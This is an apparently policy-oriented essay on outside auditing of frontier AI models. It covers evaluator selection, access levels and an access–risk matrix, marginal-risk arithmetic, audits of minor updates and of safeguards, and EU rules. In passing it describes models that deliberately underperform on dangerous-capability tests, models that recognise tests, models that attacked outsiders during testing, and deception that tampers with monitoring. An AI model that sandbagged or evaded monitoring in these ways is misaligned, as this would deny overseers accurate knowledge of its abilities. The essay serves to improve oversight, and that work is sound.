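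Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this and to the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

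METR's scope at OpenAI is also limited. It will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader scope. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three, who have a grievance, argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Even if the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that OpenAI has not cleared.

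The pilots are still useful. Transluce will report publicly which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and the two organizations intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. But OpenAI has presented the pilots as meeting the voluntary White House accord that developers signed in September, without mentioning Altman's broader pledge from the same month.

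### When the developer picks its critics

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Some critics instead compare the evaluators to accounting firms, with their conflicts of interest, and want governments to do the evaluations (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*).

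The objection holds even if every developer acts in good faith. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften findings or avoid awkward requests. A METR employee commenting on the forum post wrote that METR is not very adversarial with developers day to day, and that there are options it could use or ask for but doesn't. That may be good manners, and cooperation probably gets METR information that confrontation wouldn't, but an outsider can't tell whether this approach also has drawbacks.

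Money makes this pressure worse. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and model usage (METR's *Featured Research*), and its donors had committed about $71 million in the six months to August. It could keep operating without a developer's goodwill, but it would have much less to evaluate. Other evaluators have closer ties to developers. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially, but it is working on an arrangement with Faculty, which Accenture owns. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

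Some evidence counts against the worst version of the objection. METR published its negative review of Anthropic's risk report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, opens with a statement that no redaction had removed information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes one. So a developer can tolerate a critic, but that doesn't help critics who were never given access.

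Security is a convenient reason to keep someone out, because the concern is often real and the developer can decline to give details. OpenAI, for example, can screen each Transluce employee for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a developer could use any of them to reject a person it found inconvenient. An auditor rejected because its staff don't use hardware keys can buy some and apply again, but an auditor told that a person isn't trustworthy has no specific problem to fix. Developers could therefore be required to name the control that an applicant fails, with a narrow exception for information that would expose a real investigation.

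### Accreditation, appeals and safe harbour

An accrediting body, rather than each developer, could decide which evaluators are qualified. It would inspect an evaluator's security, finances and expertise once, so that every developer didn't have to. Developers would then accept its certificate or explain publicly why they didn't. Parts of such a system exist. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Hurel and colleagues recommend joint security standards for access. But AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an evaluator works, and a certificate would not oblige a developer to admit anyone. Accreditation can also exclude good evaluators, such as a four-person university group that does excellent work but can't afford to be accredited. And if the accrediting body relied on developers for funding or expertise, developers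 would again have influence over who is qualified.

Another remedy is an appeal. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee also receives the complete report without redactions, so findings that OpenAI removes from the public version still reach people who can act on them. This protects evaluators who already have access, but rejected applicants have no comparable route, and nobody outside the company learns how many applicants are rejected. If developers published how many applications they refused and why, people could at least see whether security accounted for most of the refusals.

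Some critics will never have an agreement with a developer, so they need another kind of protection. Developers' terms of service typically forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards, which safety researchers have to make, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues judged that developers' own researcher programmes were no substitute for independent access, because they were poorly funded, reached too few kinds of people and depended on the companies' interests. They proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and protect such researchers from account suspensions.

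A developer risks little by promising not to take legal action against researchers. The promise can depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw before publishing it and harming nobody, and it gives a criminal no new ability. Protecting researchers from suspension is more difficult, because a distiller or a criminal can also claim to be a researcher, and fraudsters already exploit security research programmes. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted third parties such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. Appeals seem safer, because the developer can still act at once against an account that looks dangerous, and an honest researcher loses a few days instead of the whole project.

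Hurel and colleagues also include safe harbour among their controls, but as a clause in an evaluator's contract, so it protects people the developer has already approved. Longpre and colleagues' version would cover critics the developer prefers to keep out. Those critics could still test only what the public can use, because safe harbour would not give them a helpful-only model, a reasoning trace or a conversation with an engineer.

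## How much access a given audit needs

Even an auditor whom the developer trusts completely shouldn't get access to everything, because each extra account or file is one more that could be compromised. The developer and auditor have to work out how much access a particular audit needs. As a starting point, Hurel and colleagues offer a matrix that rates kinds of access against kinds of risk.

The project's three workshops took place online from October to December 2025, and its 39 expert contributors included people from frontier developers. Google supported the project, which matters because a developer has an interest in how dangerous outside access looks. The conclusions don't obviously favour developers, though. The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

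### The access–risk matrix

A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. In the table, a dash marks combinations that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable, and a dagger marks ratings for which they cite research or a reported case.

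| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium† | Low† | – | High† | Medium† | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High† | Medium | – | Medium† | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium† | – | High† | High† | High† | Medium | Medium | High |
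| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium† | – | Medium† | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium† | Low† | Medium† | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium† | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix has eight kinds of access, although the paper gives the number as six in its summary and seven in the chapter that introduces the matrix. An earlier table in the paper combines training and evaluation data, which the matrix separates. The ratings don't depend on the count, but the discrepancy suggests the categories are still unsettled. The labels for access levels vary too, since Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but place raw reasoning traces at AL2 instead of AL1.

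Most of the ratings rest on the experts' judgement. Only 16 of the 47 have a citation, including 5 of the 13 "high" ratings. None of the ratings for stolen credentials or for access that continues after the audit has one. The citations mostly show that an attack can work, not that anyone has carried it out with an auditor's access. For example, the "high" rating for changing a model's internals to bypass its safeguards cites the 2023 experiment in which researchers downloaded Llama 2's weights and removed its refusals. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them as evidence accumulates.

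They conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and that queries and evaluation data carry the least. The first conclusion fits the table, since that row has four "high" ratings and no other row has more than two. The second doesn't quite fit. If "low" counts as one point, "medium" as two and "high" as three, access to configuration scores lower than queries or evaluation data, in total and on average. But adding up the ratings is crude, because it can count a leaked system prompt the same as leaked weights.

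The rule also leaves out how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Queries get a "high" rating for jailbreaks because nobody can jailbreak a model without sending it prompts, but every customer of a public model can send prompts too. Reading internals gets a "high" rating for theft because Hurel and colleagues include reading the weights in that category. An auditor who trains a probe on the developer's server and gets back only an accuracy figure would receive the same rating. The matrix is a good checklist to use before granting access, but it doesn't reliably rank audits by danger.

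### Marginal risk

To rank audits, a developer has to compare the access with what attackers can already do. Let p be the chance that the access falls into the wrong hands, H the harm an attacker could then do, and H₀ the harm the same attacker could do without it. Then

marginal risk = p × (H − H₀)

The benefit of the access is the chance q that it reveals a flaw the developer would otherwise have missed, multiplied by the harm D that fixing the flaw prevents. More access is worthwhile when

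q × D > p × (H − H₀)

Suppose an auditor's account has a 1 in 500 chance of being stolen, and deeper access has a 1% chance of revealing a flaw that would cause 100 units of harm, so the expected benefit is 1 unit. If the model is slightly better than one that anyone can download, a thief might add 10 units of harm, and the marginal risk is 0.02 units. If the model is far better, the thief might add 1,000 units, and the marginal risk is 2 units. In that case, the developer should refuse the deeper access or find precautions that cut the risk by more than half.

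These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but the formula still helps show what each precaution does. Hardware keys lower p, and accounts that expire quickly lower H. Neither changes H₀, which rises when somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model.

H₀ also depends on the attacker. A criminal with no technical skill can do less with an open-weight model than an intelligence agency can, although the criminal may find a version with the refusals already removed. An estimate based only on the most skilled attackers will understate how much a leaked account would help everyone else.

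The table applies the comparison to each form of access.

| Access | What attackers already have | What a leak would add | When the comparison favours granting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a released model | The same answers, at ordinary rates | Speed and volume | Nearly always, with a cap on volume |
| Answers from an unreleased model | Nothing from that model | An early start on distillation | When the test is small |
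| Log-probabilities | All of them for open-weight models, few or none for closed ones | The model's width and slightly better distillation | Nearly always |
| Raw reasoning | Full traces from open-weight models, mostly summaries from closed ones | Valuable training data for a rival | For hundreds of traces, but not for a large archive off the developer's servers |
| Helpful-only model | Open-weight models without their refusals | The difference in ability between the two | When the difference is small, or under strict control |
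| Activations and gradients | Both, for open-weight models | Attacks tuned to the real target, and parts of the weights if exports are large | When only small results leave the server |
| Fine-tuning | Open-weight models and a shrinking number of public services | A modified copy of a stronger model | When the copy stays on the developer's server |
| Training data and internal results | Very little | A rival's shortcut and a list of weak points | When the auditor reads them on the developer's premises |
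| Weights | Those of open-weight models | Permanent use without any safeguards | Almost never |

The comparison is least favourable before release, when H₀ is lowest because nobody outside can use the model. An audit is also most useful then, because the developer can still delay the release or fix the model. Waiting until after release would lower the marginal risk of many kinds of access, but would also remove much of the benefit. Strict controls are therefore most worthwhile in the weeks before release.

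A developer may refuse to share a helpful-only model with auditors because it would be too dangerous. But if a few auditors' accounts would add a lot of risk, then only the safeguards protect the public from a dangerous model, which is a strong reason for someone outside the company to test those safeguards.

### Whether developers can manage the risks

Charnock and colleagues agree with Casper and colleagues that developers can contain the risks of deep access, and write that these "can likely be mitigated". They point out that other industries routinely let outsiders see secrets, and protect those secrets with on-site reading rooms, escorts, staff screening and temporary accounts. Companies also volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires, so they must often think the benefits outweigh the risks.

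The case for deeper access is strongest when it includes the risks of refusing it. If a weak audit misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model to everyone, whereas a leak from an audit starts with one account. Deeper access also reduces false alarms, which could hold back a harmless model. Developers can offer nearly every method an auditor wants while keeping the weights on their own servers, so deeper access need not risk the worst outcome, a leak of the weights.

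Someone arguing for caution can answer that "likely" is a forecast. Charnock and colleagues themselves say that white-box audits of closed models were still untried in January 2026, and that tools such as enclaves must probably become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. The lack of known leaks from deep audits is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe. Even if developers had granted deep access 20 times without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per audit, because at that rate the chance of no leaks in 20 audits is (1 − 0.14)^20, or about 5%. Outsiders might also not know about a leak, since companies disclose few of their security incidents, as Hurel and colleagues note.

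Reading rooms and escorts also suit secrets that people have to read and remember, but weights are a file, and a thief who copies it once has it for good. Some of the people who want the weights work for governments. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives an idea of the attackers that developers prepare for. Its glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million, several months and no existing access to the target, but a thief who takes over an auditor's account already has access.

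The two sides disagree most sharply about AL2, which includes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in the row of their matrix with four "high" ratings. Much of the difference arises because Hurel and colleagues rate access before any controls, while Charnock and colleagues assume that safeguards are in place. The matrix row also combines changes to a private copy on the developer's server with changes to a model that other people use. With a separate copy, an expiry date and an adapter that never leaves the server, Charnock and colleagues' view seems right for a model that is already public. For an unreleased model that is far ahead in hacking or biology, the more cautious view seems right until somebody has tested those controls.

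Both arguments are mostly about people who steal or misuse access. They don't cover what happened in July 2026, when honest testers followed their plans and the models attacked outsiders. Any audit of what a model can do has to include sealing the test environment, whoever the auditor is.

### Auditing a minor update

Suppose a developer has adjusted a model that an auditor examined three months ago, and the auditor wants to know whether the update made it more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 suits minor updates. To answer the question, the auditor needs only a way to run the same test on both versions, with the refusals and classifiers off, and a description of what the developer changed.

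The auditor needs the old version as well as the old score, because small differences in the test software can shift a score as much as a small update does. The number of questions matters too. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% level of false alarms, the auditor needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

questions for each version. A rise from 20% to 25% requires about 1,100 questions, and a rise from 20% to 30% about 290. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number.

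The main threat is a stolen account on the helpful-only version. Even though the update is small and the previous version is already public, a thief gains almost as much as from the original audit. This is because the public has only had the previous version with its refusals.

The auditor doesn't need an account. The test is fixed, so the developer can run it in an enclave or on a sealed server that returns only the two scores. An enclave also hides the questions from the developer, which matters more here than in a one-off audit because the auditor wants to reuse them on the next update.

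A fixed test can't detect a danger its writers didn't think of, so the auditor should replace some questions each time. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a developer makes 12 harmless updates a year and the test wrongly signals a change 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The auditor should test again with new questions before reporting a surprising result.

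The developer is the first to decide whether an update is minor, and that judgment may be wrong. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's Code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing benchmark scores. Two models can have the same average score while one is much better at a single dangerous task. A short outside test of that task would check the developer's judgment and cost little compared with a full audit.

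### Searching for hidden dangerous abilities

Suppose a new model scores low on tests of dangerous chemistry, although it is much better than its predecessor at everything else. The auditor wants to know whether the model lacks the ability, is deliberately underperforming, or has the ability but the tests failed to elicit it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for a significant jump in ability. The auditor needs the helpful-only model, its raw reasoning and a way to fine-tune it on worked examples from the same kind of task. Fine-tuning matters most, because it let the auditors in the British sandbagging game confidently identify one of the two sandbagging models.

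Access to activations should probably come later. In published comparisons, tools that read them added little beyond good questioning, but they did reveal signs that models recognised a test without mentioning it. The auditor could check for this without white-box access by asking the developer to run such a tool on the audit's transcripts and return the share that showed signs of awareness. If the share is much higher than in ordinary use, the low chemistry score is less reassuring.

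The main threat is the copy that the audit creates. It doesn't refuse harmful requests, it may be better at chemistry than the original, and the public can't use the original yet, so H₀ is low. The developer should take the usual precautions for a fine-tuned copy, such as limiting access to named users and setting an end date, and should also cut the server off from the internet. Software on the server can grade the answers and return scores, so the auditor only has to read a small sample of the dangerous ones.

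This kind of audit also takes longer than the others. The British auditors had 240 person-hours for five models and still ran out of time. Three people working eight-hour days would need ten business days to put in that many hours. They would have 120 hours in one week and 480 in 20 business days.

Deeper access can only partly make up for a lack of time. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an auditor needs, but Charnock and colleagues observe that auditors with little time can't use much extra information, and that deeper access usually takes more time to use. Activations and internal reports are therefore less useful than they seem if a developer offers them for only four days.

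Even a good audit leaves some doubt, whatever the result. If the model fails after training, it may still have an ability that another method would bring out. If it succeeds, it may have learned some of the chemistry from the worked examples, so the developer can't conclude that it was hiding anything.

### Testing safeguards

In the third audit, the auditor wants to know how often a determined person could get seriously harmful help from the product the public will use, despite the model's refusals and the classifiers around it.

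The auditor needs the product as customers will get it, but without the usual limits on volume, and the ability to switch off each layer of safeguards. Suppose the model's training makes it refuse 90% of the harmful requests in a test, and the classifiers alone stop 95%. If the layers fail independently, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the requests get through both. If every request that gets past the classifiers also gets past the model, 5% get through, ten times as many. The auditor has to test the layers together to find out which figure is closer to the truth, and test each layer alone to show the developer where to improve. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the auditor needs about 600 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure.

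Classifier scores also help, and developers have already shared them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, these scores along with several versions of their classifiers, details of the safeguards' design, content policies and known vulnerabilities.

An auditor doesn't need gradients to test how well a closed model withstands attacks from the public. Using gradients, like fine-tuning the model, simulates a stronger attacker than the public, so if the model failed, it would be hard to tell whether the public could cause the same failure.

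At least for a model that is already public, the main threat is the auditor's record of which attacks worked, rather than the auditor's account. The auditor can keep successful attacks on the developer's server, report them immediately, and publish only the failure rate and the type of weakness until the developer has fixed it. If the attacks also work on other developers' models, those developers need to know too, so the contract should allow the auditor to tell them.

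The result covers only the attacks the auditor tried and the product as it was when tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and become invalid when any of them changes materially. That would suit this audit especially well, because a developer can change a classifier's threshold in an afternoon.

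### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is the most specific of the current rules on auditors' access, but it is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access and enough information, time and resources.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as what developers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. This is partly circular, because if every developer gave auditors only a chat window, that could become best practice. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice isn't necessarily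 enough to comply, and they read the Code as requiring at least AL1.

The Code is clearer about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given more. In 2025, outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers can reasonably object to the longer period because a model may change so much in 20 business days that the auditor tests a version nobody will release. A developer that held back each of six updates a year would also wait for audits on 120 of about 250 working days. The objection is weaker for a major new model, which the developer may have been training for months, and shorter tests of minor updates would remove much of the delay.

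The Code also requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that a model's weights have been stolen. Because the deadline runs from when the developer finds out, an auditor's contract should require the auditor to tell the developer about a breach within hours. Otherwise the AI Office may hear about it weeks late without anyone having missed the Code's deadline.

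The European Commission can also act without relying on the Code. Under the AI Act's *Article 92*, as the Commission presents it, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and demand access, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. The detailed rules are in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

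These powers go further than any access developers have agreed to give auditors. The Commission may ask for source code, weights, the machines that run the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. Its request must fit the purpose of the evaluation and specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A strict cap on exports might count as such a constraint if the Commission needs a large set of activations, though the regulation doesn't settle that.

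The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs that could record the Commission's access, as far as confidentiality requires. This protects the test questions and prevents the developer from learning what the Commission suspects. But logs are one of the main defences against theft, and without them a developer may not notice that a thief has taken over an expert's account. The Commission could keep the logs itself, or let the developer's server record how much data leaves but not its content. Otherwise the safety of the weights would depend on the security of the Commission and its experts.

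The regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before the appointment. The Commission must also consider the expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward, because the organisations with the most experience of testing closed models tend to have such contracts, though they aren't automatically excluded. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides, so the developer can't choose its own examiner.

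By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and OpenAI itself negotiated the limits of the pilots it presents as meeting the accord.

### How sure an audit can make anyone

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show the public how much to rely on an audit's conclusion, which rules about access and time don't do. The assurance levels describe how confident the auditor can be about the company as well as the model, while AL1 to AL3 describe what the auditor receives. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates, and the dates for the higher levels depend on large investments.

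| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What it can miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, with reasoning and logits; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents; records of decisions; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
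| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody knows yet | Possibly late 2027 |

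The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit if developers followed the advice. But they are candid about the limits of each level. At AAL-1, for example, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it.

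By these standards, an audit that lasts only the Code's 20 business days can provide limited assurance at best, however deep the access. The search for hidden chemistry abilities, for example, could justify a statement that the auditor found none in four weeks of testing, including fine-tuning. It couldn't rule out a more dangerous version on the company's servers, because the auditor would not have checked for other versions.

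Higher assurance also needs a rule for refused access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disputes. A developer could still withhold activations for security reasons, but it would have to name the risk and explain why no safer form of access would answer the auditor's question. Such a refusal would be hard to justify if the auditor had asked only for the accuracy of a probe run on the developer's own server.
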